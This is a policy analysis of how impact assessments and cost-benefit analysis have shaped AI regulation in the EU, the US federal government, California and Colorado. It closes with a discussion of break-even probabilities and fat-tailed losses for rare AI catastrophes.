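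The EU has also added AI rules without an impact assessment, including the general-purpose AI duties. The Omnibus on AI adds a ban on AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent or produce child sexual abuse material. The Commission had not proposed this ban. Lawmakers called it urgent and apparently did not order an impact assessment. Whether a measure gets a full assessment seems to depend more on how quickly politicians want it and who drafts it than on whether it adds or removes rules.

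The double standard is easier to see when officials estimate the cost of complying with a rule but not its safety benefits. A new rule then looks like a cost with some vague advantages, and repealing it looks like a clear gain. Requiring an assessment for every repeal wouldn't fix this unless officials also had to estimate what people would lose, or at least how large the loss would have to be to cancel out the savings.

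### What counts as urgent?

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, examined three cases in which the Commission skipped its own procedures, none of them about AI. Two involved loosening rules, one on companies' supply chains and the other on farming. The third involved proposals to add rules against migrant smuggling. In November 2025 Anjinho found shortcomings in all three cases that together amounted to maladministration.

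The Commission had called all three proposals urgent, citing reasons as different as its leaders' new political priorities, farmers' protests and geopolitical change. Its rules allowed exceptions for urgency but did not define the word, and Anjinho concluded that almost anything could qualify if the Commission's leaders said so. Departments had less than 24 hours over a weekend to comment on the supply-chain proposal. In the farming case, the Commission published its supporting evidence after lawmakers had approved the change. In the European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman finds maladministration in how Commission prepared urgent legislative proposals*, Anjinho accepted that the Commission must be able to act quickly, but insisted that some principles of good law-making still apply.

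The European Commission replied in February 2026 that it had hurried for objective reasons in all three cases. It promised to record and explain future exceptions and to consider clearer criteria. It set out those criteria in its April 2026 communication, *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook*. The Commission now regards a situation as urgent if the EU must act swiftly to "avert significant harm, fulfil legal obligations or seize a critical opportunity". It will consider shocks and crises, the consequences of waiting, legal deadlines, and any "political context" that makes action urgent.

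An urgent proposal with significant effects should still have an impact assessment "where feasible", and the Regulatory Scrutiny Board will make recommendations on the assessment but cannot reject it. In exceptional cases, the commissioner for better regulation can waive the assessment. Officials must then publish a shorter analysis, including costs and benefits, within three months of the proposal.

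The Commission argues that a lighter procedure will lead to more analysis overall, because officials who can write a short, focused assessment have less reason to ask for an exemption, and the Board will see proposals that used to bypass it. This is plausible, given how many proposals arrived without any assessment under the stricter rules.

In *Deregulating Better Regulation* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the law professor Alberto Alemanno argues that the Commission has turned its bad habits of 2025 into a standing procedure. His main objections are to the "political context" test, because the Commission can create that context itself, and to the rule that the Board cannot review whether a proposal is really urgent. He goes too far in suggesting that an emergency will free the Commission from nearly all procedure, because the communication still provides, in principle, for an open call for evidence.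 His point about the Board is stronger, because no independent body checks the decision that most affects how much scrutiny a proposal receives.

Anjinho closed the cases in June 2026, but she was not convinced. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) calls the reference to political context too vague and warns that urgent law-making could become the norm. It also notes that the promise to record exceptions seems to cover only requests from departments, while the requests in these cases came from the Commission's leadership. The complainants had also pointed out that the commissioner who grants exemptions is responsible for simplification, and so may be asked to exempt his own proposals.

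The Commission justified skipping an impact assessment for the Omnibus on AI by saying the changes were technical, so a better definition of urgency would not have changed that decision. The communication puts such proposals in a separate category, "targeted initiatives", which make existing laws work better without significantly altering their aims. These will get a lighter assessment and recommendations from the Board. That is more than the Omnibus on AI received, but the Commission decides which proposals qualify.

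In the communication, the Commission also addresses the gap that let the duties on general-purpose AI pass without an impact assessment. It proposes that Parliament and the Council agree on what makes an amendment "substantial" and then estimate the effects of their own substantial amendments, using a simple method for the costs. Its examples are amendments that extend a law to small companies, raise compliance costs, add reporting duties or require more public spending, and none of them removes or postpones a protection.

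## Have required analyses stopped AI rules in the United States?

Required analysis hasn't clearly stopped any major AI rule in the United States, though in California it gave opponents of one rule a large figure to cite against it. The federal AI rules that failed did so because a new president took office or officials disagreed. Legislatures don't have to assess their own bills, but California and Colorado both turned to expert groups when an AI law ran into trouble, with quite different results.

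### A frontier AI rule on its way through Washington

Suppose Congress tells the Commerce Department to set testing requirements for the most capable AI models. The department drafts a rule requiring outside experts to check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon before it is released. It expects the rule to cost $300 million a year, mainly because it would delay product launches. That cost makes the rule economically significant, so it needs a full cost-benefit analysis and a review by OIRA.

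The department's economists will struggle to price the benefit because they would have to estimate how likely an AI-assisted attack is and how much testing reduces the chance. But a rule can go ahead without those numbers. Caroline Cecot and Robert Hahn looked at 167 economically significant rules from 2015 to 2018 and found that agencies had put figures on at least some of the costs and some of the benefits for only 37. Agencies also often write the analysis after they have chosen the rule. The greater danger at this stage is that an official who was never keen on the rule will take the $300 million as a reason to drop it quietly.

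OIRA has roughly 50 staff, most of them career civil servants, and the president can dismiss its head. If the president wants the testing rule, OIRA's economists are unlikely to stop it. Bridget Dooling, who used to work there, says the staff call losing this kind of argument "getting rolled". They have more influence over narrow technical rules with detailed figures, where they can show, for example, that a slightly higher threshold would halve the cost. They have less to bargain with when an analysis describes a catastrophe in words rather than figures.

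OIRA's strictness also depends on who runs it. Under John Graham, George W. Bush's first appointee to the post, it sent 14 drafts back to agencies in 2001 and four in 2002, then no more than two a year. Agencies withdraw drafts more often, about 6% of the time, but withdrawals can have many causes.

A developer would then probably sue, since somebody challenges almost every major rule in court. A typical administration wins about 70% of these cases. Judges ask whether the agency's decision was "arbitrary and capricious", which mostly means checking that the agency gave a sensible reason for each important choice. In 2013 a federal appeals court upheld a rule on collecting data that might help prevent financial crises, although the regulator had not put a dollar value on that benefit. The court held that the law does not require agencies "to measure the immeasurable". Cass Sunstein, a former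 head of OIRA, has argued that a court should accept even a $600 million rule against financial crises without a break-even analysis, although an agency would be wise to do one.

In the MetLife case, however, the court ruled against the regulators, partly because they had refused to consider cost. The Commerce Department could avoid that mistake by estimating the cost of testing and explaining why it can't reliably quantify the benefit.

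This argument gives good reason to think that analysis would seldom determine what happens to a frontier AI rule. But it mostly applies to an administration that wants the rule and judges who follow precedent, and it was stronger in early 2024 than it is now.

### What has changed since 2024

In June 2024 the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended "Chevron deference", under which judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The decision concerns what a law allows an agency to do, not how well the agency weighs costs and benefits. If the Commerce Department relied on an old statute that never mentions AI to require testing, a court would now decide for itself what that statute covers. The decision would matter much less if Congress had clearly told the department to require testing. Judges who have become less willing to trust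 agencies on law may also trust them less on economics, though this is a guess.

The ten-for-one order of January 2025, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), is a more direct obstacle. For each new rule, an agency must find ten regulations to eliminate and offset the new rule's cost by cutting existing costs. The White House budget director also gives each agency a yearly allowance, which can be negative, for new regulatory costs. The agency can't exceed the allowance unless a law requires the rule or the director approves it in writing. As in Britain's "one in, two out" policy, a new rule's benefits don't count against its costs.

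But the order has large exemptions. It does not apply to regulations on military, national security, homeland security or foreign affairs functions, and the director can exempt others. A rule on biological weapons could plausibly qualify for an exemption, but a rule on chatbots that give bad medical advice probably couldn't. The cost allowance also would not block the testing rule if Congress had ordered it.

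Evidence from Trump's first term suggests that such limits can constrain agencies less than expected. His earlier orders included a two-for-one rule and cost caps. GAO examined five of the agencies that had deregulated most, and three said they had not needed to postpone any planned rules. The Coast Guard, however, put aside 13 projects. The ten-for-one rule is stricter, so agencies may respond differently this time.

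The same order brought back the 2003 edition of Circular A-4, replacing the 2023 edition, which had applied to newly proposed rules for less than a year. The 2023 edition's lower discount rate would have helped rules against distant harms, but the harms from frontier AI may not be distant. Preventing $100 million of damage five years from now is worth about $91 million at the 2023 edition's 2% rate, compared with $86 million at the 2003 edition's 3% rate and $71 million at its 7% rate. A testing rule whose benefits over the next five years exceed its costs would usually still pass that test under the 2003 edition, but a rule on asbestos or climate might not.

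In February 2025 another order, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025), extended OIRA's review to independent regulators, except for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. Under the order, OIRA finished its first review of a Federal Communications Commission rule since 1982 in May 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*. The order also forbids agency staff to take a legal position that contradicts the president or the attorney general. Congress could therefore no longer shield a new AI regulator from White House oversight simply by making it independent.

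White House guidance tells these newly covered agencies to regulate only when a law requires it, when they need to interpret a law, or when there is a compelling public need, such as markets failing to protect health and safety. Frontier AI testing fits that example reasonably well, because a developer would bear only a small part of the damage from an attack that its model made possible.

OIRA now reviews deregulation more lightly than new regulation. Under an October 2025 memo, it is to review deregulatory actions in 28 days instead of 90, or in 14 days if the rule being repealed is unlawful. The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) reports that agencies need not quantify certain benefits of deregulation, such as "increases in the scope of private freedom". An agency that wanted to repeal the testing rule could therefore count the $300 million saving,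 describe the gain in freedom without quantifying it, and have OIRA's answer within a month.

Together these changes give a president who dislikes AI rules more ways to block them, but they are much less of an obstacle to a president who wants such rules, because presidents can waive or revoke their own orders.

### Three Commerce Department rules

The Commerce Department has worked on several rules for frontier AI and the chips used to build it. In September 2024 it proposed that companies report every quarter on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and on very large computing clusters. Companies would have had to describe their training plans, safety tests and protections against model theft, but their models would not have had to pass any test.

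The department expected the reports to take all the companies together about 5,000 hours a year. Even at $500 an hour, that would cost $2.5 million, an eightieth of the $200 million threshold that then triggered a full cost-benefit analysis. That threshold was itself double the usual one. The department never made the rule final because the proposal carried out Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked on 20 January 2025.

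A rule that Biden's officials did finish lasted only a few months longer. It restricted exports of AI chips and, for the first time, of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. As Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* describes, the department published the rule on 13 January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply. The outgoing administration could act quickly because export rules are exempt from many of the usual procedures, including the duty to publish a proposal and wait for comments. But in May the next administration's head of export controls, Jeffery Kessler, told officials not to enforce the rule.

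On 13 March 2026 the department withdrew the third rule while it was under review at OIRA. The draft would have required American permission to export AI chips to anywhere in the world. The government's website recorded only that the review had ended and the draft had been withdrawn, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected differing views within the administration on how to lead in AI and protect national security (Freifeld 2026). Freifeld also reported that people who knew the draft thought it quite burdensome. Cost may therefore have contributed, but nothing suggests that OIRA's economists found a fault in the analysis. The official statistics will still count the draft as a rule withdrawn during review.

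### Studies ordered in Washington

Biden's 2023 order also required a study of AI models whose weights anyone can download. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency published the study in July 2024 and recommended that the government monitor the risks but not restrict such models for the time being. Nobody had drafted a restriction, so the study did not replace one, though it may have made one less likely.

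Congress can impose a duty and order a study in the same law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would do both. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025, and it was still before Congress in 2026. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them, or pay at least $1 million a day. Within about a year, the department would have to use what it had learned to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

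If Congress never acted on the recommendations, developers would still have to submit to testing until the programme expired. An amendment that kept the report but removed the testing requirement would make the bill a clear case of analysis substituting for action.

### California's $3.5 billion estimate

California is a better test of whether an impact assessment can weaken an AI rule. State agencies there must write a standardised assessment for any regulation with an economic impact of more than $50 million, and the state's finance department comments on it. The California Privacy Protection Agency had to write one for a package of rules that would mainly require businesses to audit their cybersecurity, assess the risks of some uses of personal data, and let people opt out of automated decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. The rules on automated decisions were the ones people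 called AI regulation.

In August 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) estimated that the package would cover 52,326 businesses and cost them $3.5 billion in the first year and an average of about $1 billion a year over a decade. It expected much larger benefits, rising to $66.3 billion a year by 2036, almost all from reduced cybercrime.

The California Department of Finance (2024) accepted the general method but found some strange results. The agency had described a $6 billion gain in tax revenue as 0.3% of the state's revenue, when the true share was 2–3%. It also expected investment across California to end up nearly 36% higher, which is hard to believe for privacy rules. The finance department asked the agency to explain.

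Genest and Williams, two consultants working for the California Chamber of Commerce, found a worse problem. *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA* (2024) showed that the agency had miscalculated how fast cybercrime was growing. It had divided the total growth over several years by the number of years, then compounded the result. For example, if losses triple in four years, they have grown by 200%, which the agency's method converts to 50% a year. Compounded over four years, that rate would multiply losses by about five. The correct rate is about 32%.

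The effect over a decade was enormous. The agency had projected that reported cybercrime losses would reach $105.2 billion in 2036, and with the correct rates the figure is $9.2 billion. It assumed that only 20% of losses are reported and that the rules would prevent 12.6% of the total. The benefit in 2036 changes as follows:

Agency's version: $105.2bn ÷ 0.20 × 0.126 ≈ $66.3bn

With the growth rates corrected: $9.2bn ÷ 0.20 × 0.126 ≈ $5.8bn

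Even $5.8 billion is well above the average yearly cost, so the mistake alone doesn't show that the rules were a bad idea. But the other two assumptions were weak. The 20% came from a study of ransomware, which accounts for about 1% of the losses. The 12.6% came from an IBM report on factors such as staff shortages and complicated security systems, which the rules did not directly address. Without the adjustment for unreported crime, the benefit in 2036 is about $1.2 billion, and it falls below $1 billion if the rules prevent 10% of losses instead of 12.6%.

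The consultants also reasonably argued that the agency had left out costs, including those of companies outside California and the continuing work of handling opt-outs. Their largest figure had much weaker support. They took a forecast that AI could add 7% to economic output, worth about $400 billion a year in California, and suggested that discouraging even a small fraction of automated decision-making would cost tens of billions of dollars. They had no evidence of how much of it the rules would discourage.

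### How the rules became narrower

Eighteen state legislators wrote to the agency on 19 February 2025 to object to its regulations on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) and AI. The California Legislature's *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (2025) said the board had advanced rules it knew would cost $3.5 billion in the first year and eliminate 98,000 jobs. The letter's lead signer confirmed to Bloomberg Law that the California Chamber of Commerce had drafted it (*California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency’s AI Rule*, 2025).

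The $3.5 billion covered the entire package, including $2.1 billion for cybersecurity audits and about $0.8 billion for the rules on automated decisions. The letter also left out the benefits and the later job gains in the same assessment. A more careful letter could have made a stronger complaint, that the assessment listed a cost of about $0.8 billion for the rules on automated decisions but no priced benefit. The agency had attributed all of the benefits it could price to the audits and risk assessments, and had described the benefits of the rules on automated decisions, such as fairness and control over personal data, only in words.

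At its 4 April meeting, the board asked staff to scale down the draft, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Later that month, Governor Gavin Newsom also wrote to the board, warning of "substantial costs" and telling it not to venture "into areas beyond its mandate". KQED published the letter in *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He’s on Big Tech’s Side*. The board approved a narrower draft on 1 May.

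The new draft covered automated decisions only where software replaces human judgement, or nearly does. Supporters of the original rules told LAist's *California regulator weakens AI rules* that employers could now escape by claiming that a tool merely advises a human manager. The board also dropped targeted advertising and removed the phrase "artificial intelligence". Companies that train AI on personal data would have to assess the risks only if they intended the system for certain sensitive uses. The agency revised its estimates to match:

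| | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cost over ten years | $9.7bn | $4.8bn |
| First-year cost of the rules on automated decisions | $834m | $143m |
| Businesses covered by those rules | about 52,000 | 5,233 |
| Jobs lost in the first year | 98,000 | 92,000 |
| Benefits in the first year | $1.5bn | $1.0bn |
| Benefits in the tenth year | $66.3bn | $111bn |
| Benefits over ten years | $186bn | $282bn |

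Some of the fall in estimated cost came from correcting the baseline rather than from weakening the rules. The California Privacy Protection Agency expected its changes to cut the work of an audit by 25%. It also decided that existing law already required every business to use a recognised security framework, which saves 30% of the hours, and that the baseline should have included this saving from the start. For a business whose estimate had not already included the 30% saving, the two cuts together reduce the hours by almost half, and the correction accounts for more than half of that reduction. Some of the alarming cost that legislators quoted in February was therefore never a cost of the rules.

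The rise in benefits is even odder because the agency had narrowed the rules and phased in the audits more slowly. It seems to have kept the mistake about growth rates. The tenth year had moved from 2036 to 2037, and one more year of growth at 66%, the agency's uncorrected rate for corporate data breaches, raises $66.3 billion to about $110 billion. By this calculation, delaying the rules by a year increased their estimated benefits by almost $100 billion.

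The comparison with other options was no more useful. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* lists the cost of a less strict alternative as $7.8 billion, $3 billion more than the cost of the agency's chosen rules. The agency appears to have updated the figures for its own rules but not for the alternatives.

The assessment gave opponents an official cost estimate, but they also had other advantages. Their main legal argument was that voters had never authorised the agency to regulate AI. Two leaders who favoured stronger rules, including the board member in charge of drafting, had left. Alastair Mactaggart, another board member, worried that lawsuits would overwhelm the agency's small staff. Businesses and their associations had submitted 90% of the comments on the draft before the agency's listening sessions. If the agency hadn't published a cost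 estimate, they would surely have produced their own, as German industry did for REACH. Without the assessment, the board would probably still have narrowed the rules, though perhaps by less.

The state still approved the rules on 22 September 2025. They took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses have until 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. The ballot measure that created the agency also required the agency to write such rules, so it could not realistically have dropped them altogether.

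### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's two frontier AI bills did not need an economic assessment, because that requirement applies to agencies, not the legislature, but a study was still carried out between the two bills. The first, SB 1047 by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of very large models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass deaths. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and called for rules based on evidence. He also announced that a group of experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, would advise the state on safeguards.

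On that day, the study met every part of the test for substitution. A concrete rule had been under consideration, the governor chose expert advice instead, and nobody was obliged to act on it. Supporters of SB 1047 had good reason to expect that nothing would follow the report.

The experts published their final report in June 2025. They recommended that developers disclose how they manage risks, that the state collect reports of serious incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers and encourage outside evaluation. Wiener already had a smaller bill in progress, SB 53, which mainly covered whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing centre. In July he added requirements for disclosure and incident reporting. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

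| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Models that took over 10²⁶ operations and $100m to train | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with yearly revenue over $500m |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
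| Largest fines | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, more for repeat violations | $1m per violation |

The biggest loss is the duty of care. SB 1047 would have let the state sue a developer whose precautions were unreasonable, whereas SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish their own precautions and follow them. A developer with a weak plan can therefore comply, provided the plan covers the required topics. SB 53's duties also began in January 2026, a year after most of SB 1047's would have.

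SB 53 does have some advantages. Large developers must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which may be more capable than any they sell. The state must review the law's definitions every year from 2027. The law is also in force, which is an advantage over a stronger bill that the governor would not sign.

The study is not to blame for every provision that was dropped. The experts favoured outside evaluation, and one version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement. Newsom would presumably have vetoed SB 1047 even without a panel to appoint. The report may well have made SB 53 harder to veto, because he had asked for the advice and the bill followed much of it.

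### Colorado's postponements

Colorado's AI Act, SB 205, covered automated decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and health care, not frontier AI. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The law was due to take effect in February 2026, which left almost two years to improve it, and the state set up a task force to suggest changes.

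The task force reported in February 2025. Its members agreed on some small changes but still disagreed about the main questions, such as which decisions the law should cover and what companies should have to do. Attempts to amend the law that spring failed. In August, legislators postponed the law to 30 June 2026.

A later bipartisan committee made more progress, perhaps because another deadline was approaching. It recommended the changes that became SB 26-189, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Polis signed the bill on 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the old law was due to take effect. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

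Colorado still requires companies to tell people about important automated decisions and keep records. Companies no longer have a general duty of care or have to write a yearly impact assessment, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Dean Ball had criticised these company-written assessments. Colorado removed this kind of impact assessment from its law after studying the subject for two years, and no government cost-benefit analysis decided the matter.

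Lawmakers postponed the law because they couldn't agree on what to change, so the studies alone don't explain the delay. Nobody needed to wait for the first task force, which reported a year before the original start date. The state's governor had doubts about the law, industry opposed it, and the Trump administration was trying to override state AI laws.

### Which studies led to rules?

In California, the governor who commissioned the frontier AI report was willing to sign a law, and Wiener had a bill ready that could include the report's recommendations. Britain's copyright studies lacked both advantages because ministers opposed the disclosure rule and the bill it belonged to had already passed.

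It also helped when a group gave legislators something to vote on. Colorado's first task force mostly described a disagreement, and the legislature remained stuck. The later committee produced a compromise in time for a deadline that legislators could not ignore, which led to a law weaker than the one it replaced.

A legal duty to make a rule offers some protection from an unfavorable assessment. California's privacy agency could scale back its rules but had to issue some, much as the Department of Transportation eventually had to require rear-view cameras. The Commerce Department's reporting rule lacked this protection because it depended on a presidential order, so a new president could end it however little it cost.

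All three California and Colorado measures became weaker. Studies may have contributed by giving opponents more time to organise, and the privacy agency's assessment also gave them a figure to quote. But at least two of the strong versions were in trouble before anyone studied them. Newsom had already vetoed the stronger frontier bill when the experts began work, and Polis had doubts about the Colorado law when he signed it.

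## Can cost-benefit analysis handle an unlikely AI catastrophe?

Cost-benefit analysis can show how likely an AI catastrophe would have to be for a rule to be worth its cost, but it usually can't establish the actual probability. Much of the argument about frontier AI rules depends on that probability.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a rule lowers the risk of some disaster. Its expected benefit in a year is:

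expected benefit = p × r × L

Here p is the probability that the disaster happens in a given year without the rule, r is the share of that risk the rule removes, and L is the loss if it happens. If a disaster would cost £30 billion and has a 5% chance of happening each year, a rule that removes a tenth of the risk has an expected benefit of £150 million a year.

The rule is worth its yearly cost, C, when p × r × L is at least C. Dividing both sides by r × L gives the break-even probability, p*:

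p* = C / (r × L)

Suppose a testing rule for frontier models costs £100 million a year and removes 10% of the risk. For a £30 billion loss, the break-even probability, p*, is 3.3% a year. For a £1 trillion loss, about a third of what the UK produces in a year, it is 0.1%. A minister who puts the chance of disaster at 1% a year should reject the rule in the first case and accept it in the second.

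The break-even probability is much lower for extinction. British departments value preventing one death at roughly £2 million, so the deaths of all 69 million people in the UK would count as a loss of about £140 trillion. The table shows the break-even probability for a rule costing £100 million at each of the three losses.

| Loss | Rule removes 1% of the risk | Rule removes 10% | Rule removes 50% |
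|---|---|---|---|
| £30 billion | 33% | 3.3% | 0.7% |
| £1 trillion | 1% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| £140 trillion | 0.007% | 0.0007% | 0.00014% |

Break-even analysis works best when every reasonable estimate of p falls on the same side of p*. If experts' estimates range from 0.5% to 5% a year and the loss would be £1 trillion, the 10% rule passes whichever expert is right. If the loss would be £30 billion, the result depends on which expert is right.

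### What analysts don't know

When the US Department of Transportation assessed rear-view cameras, it could count the people run over by reversing drivers. Nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes, and a few years without one are weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the yearly risk were 39%, there would be a 5% chance of six years in a row without a catastrophe. Ruling out a yearly risk above 0.1% with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 years without one, and developers replace their models every few months.

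Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) conclude in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. They contrast AI with industries where regulators set numerical limits on risk. In American aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Engineers can estimate such figures by testing parts and studying past failures. For AI, they recommend that companies base decisions mainly on what a model can do, which is easier to test, and use a limit on risk to help set the capability thresholds.

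The share of risk that a rule removes, r, is just as uncertain. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons achieves nothing if the company releases a dangerous model anyway, or if an attacker can get the same help from another company's model. If the testing rule removes 1% of the risk instead of 10%, the break-even probability is ten times higher.

Analysts also have to list disasters before they can estimate them, and a scenario that nobody lists gets a probability of zero. This is a particular problem for broad measures such as incident reporting, which is partly meant to find dangers that nobody had thought of.

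The formula also handles irreversible losses badly. It gives a certain loss of £1 billion a year the same weight as a 0.1% yearly chance of losing £1 trillion. A government that loses £1 billion every year can notice and change its policy, but nobody can correct the mistake after an extinction. The law professor Livermore (2022) adds in *Catastrophic Risk Review* that the value of everyone alive at the time understates the loss from extinction, because later generations would be lost too. Discounting shrinks that part of the loss. At the 7% rate in American guidance, one death today counts as much as about 870 deaths a century from now.

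Finally, costs are easier to count than benefits, as the EU's 2021 assessment of the AI Act showed. Almost every rule against catastrophe fails a cost-benefit test that includes only effects that have been given a monetary value. Break-even analysis avoids that error by turning the missing benefit into a question about probability, but it still needs values for r and L.

### When the worst cases dominate the average

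Disasters vary in size, so L has to be an average. For some kinds of loss, the average depends almost entirely on the worst cases. A Pareto distribution describes losses of this kind, in which small ones are common and a few are enormous. The probability that a loss is greater than x is:

P(loss > x) = (m / x)^α

The minimum loss is m, and α is the tail index. A lower tail index means a "fatter" tail, with more frequent extreme losses. If m is £1 billion and α is 0.5, half of all disasters cost more than £4 billion, a tenth more than £100 billion, and one in a hundred more than £10 trillion.

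When the tail index is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite. To get a usable number, an analyst has to assume a maximum loss, M. With a tail index of 0.5, the average then works out neatly:

expected loss = √(m × M)

Raising the maximum loss from £1 trillion to £100 trillion raises the expected loss from about £32 billion to about £316 billion. Half of disasters still cost less than about £4 billion, but the break-even probability for the testing rule falls from 3.2% to 0.3%. The rule could therefore pass or fail because of an assumption about disasters far larger than any on record.

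A tail index of 0.5 is extreme, and nobody knows the right value for AI. With an index of 1.5, the same change in the maximum raises the expected loss only from £2.9 billion to £3.0 billion. An analyst would need to know how fat the tail is to judge whether the maximum matters, and only a long record of disasters could show that.

The economist Martin Weitzman published a related result about climate change in 2009, which he called the dismal theorem. In his model, people estimate how variable the future is from limited data. Because they can't be sure of that variability, they give very bad outcomes a higher probability than they would if they knew it, which gives the distribution a fat tail. Weitzman also made a standard assumption in economics, that an extra pound is worth more to people the poorer they are, and that its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Together,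 these imply that there is no upper limit on how much people should give up today for one certain extra unit of consumption in the future, unless the analyst limits how bad outcomes can get.

In the Pareto example, the average loss in pounds is infinite if losses have no maximum. In Weitzman's model, the loss is finite because society can't lose more than everything it has. The infinity comes instead from the value placed on the last small amounts of consumption. Weitzman also derived the fat tail from people's limited data, while the Pareto example assumes it.

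William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only in special cases, where the tail is fat enough and the value of consumption rises without limit as consumption nears zero. He also found its implication hard to believe, because people who valued survival that way would spend almost everything they had to prevent a minute chance of a killer asteroid. And he pointed out that governments can learn about climate change and correct their policies before the worst happens.

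Weitzman, who did not think anyone should spend an infinite amount, made the practical point that the answer depends heavily on where the analyst puts the floor. Nordhaus's objections don't resolve where it should go. His point about learning is a good one for climate change, which unfolds over decades, but it applies to AI only if the danger grows slowly enough for governments to respond.

### What official guidance tells analysts to do

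HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) covers catastrophes briefly. It advises analysts to consider tail risks "proportionately" and warns that the usual ways of showing uncertainty often miss them. One such measure is the P90 value, which only one case in ten exceeds. In the Pareto example with a maximum of £100 trillion, the P90 value is about £95 billion, less than a third of the average. The Treasury also accepts that estimating probabilities is often "challenging and subjective".

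Other parts of the manual have more effect on an AI rule. The standard period for assessing a regulation is ten years, so a harm in year fifteen normally doesn't count. Analysts also count only effects on UK residents, who are less than 1% of the world's population. This excludes nearly all the deaths in a global catastrophe, but also any costs to foreign developers that aren't passed on to British customers. Those costs could be large for a frontier AI rule, because most of the developers are abroad.

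HM Treasury considers some effects, including national security, generally impossible to price. When the main benefit is one of these, officials can use cost-effectiveness analysis, which compares the cost of different ways to reach the same goal. This could show that one AI testing scheme is cheaper than another, but not whether testing is worth paying for.

The British discount rate of 3.5% already includes an allowance for catastrophe. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* puts the allowance at 1 percentage point, although this also covers some ordinary economic risk. The reasoning is that future benefits are worth less if a disaster might prevent people from enjoying them. HM Treasury explains in a policy paper that a high allowance implies society should consume more in the near term. This is odd for a rule meant to prevent catastrophe, because a greater danger would reduce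 the value of the rule's later benefits, and the method gives no credit for reducing the danger. Over ten years, however, the allowance lowers a benefit by only about 10%.

The Treasury discounts effects on life and health at a lower rate, 1.5%. An independent review by Freeman and Groom, *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review*, recommends a single rate of 3% for all effects. A life saved in thirty years would then count for 41% of a life saved today, compared with 64% now. But the reviewers would let the Treasury exempt projects with "significant social insurance properties", which presumably means projects that help most when society is doing badly. A rule that prevented an AI catastrophe would be a good candidate for that exemption.

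The European Commission's 2000 communication on the precautionary principle allows officials to act when a scientific evaluation finds a possible danger but can't determine the risk with enough certainty. They should keep any measure proportionate, examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting, and review the measure as the science improves. Officials can therefore act without a reliable estimate of the probability of catastrophe, but the principle doesn't specify how much to spend.

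In the US, the 2003 edition of Circular A-4 tells agencies to analyse uncertainty formally, with probabilities, if a rule would have effects of more than $1 billion a year. If they can't put a dollar value on an important benefit, they should consider a "threshold" (break-even) analysis. They may also test a lower discount rate when a rule affects future generations.

Livermore thinks better methods would solve only the smaller part of the American problem. OIRA reviews rules that agencies decide to propose, so an agency that never drafts a rule on AI and biological weapons doesn't have to justify that choice. He calls this "the choice not to act", and argues that inaction makes most catastrophic risks worse. He proposes that OIRA run a Catastrophic Risk Review to look for dangers the government is neglecting and for responses worth their cost, including new laws and research. George W. Bush's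 OIRA did something similar on a small scale when it sent agencies "prompt letters" suggesting rules to consider.

This proposal would address an imbalance, because the present system examines the costs of acting much more closely than the costs of doing nothing. But it would need more staff, as Livermore says, and unless someone had to respond to the findings, governments could cite the review itself instead of making a rule.

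### Keeping options open

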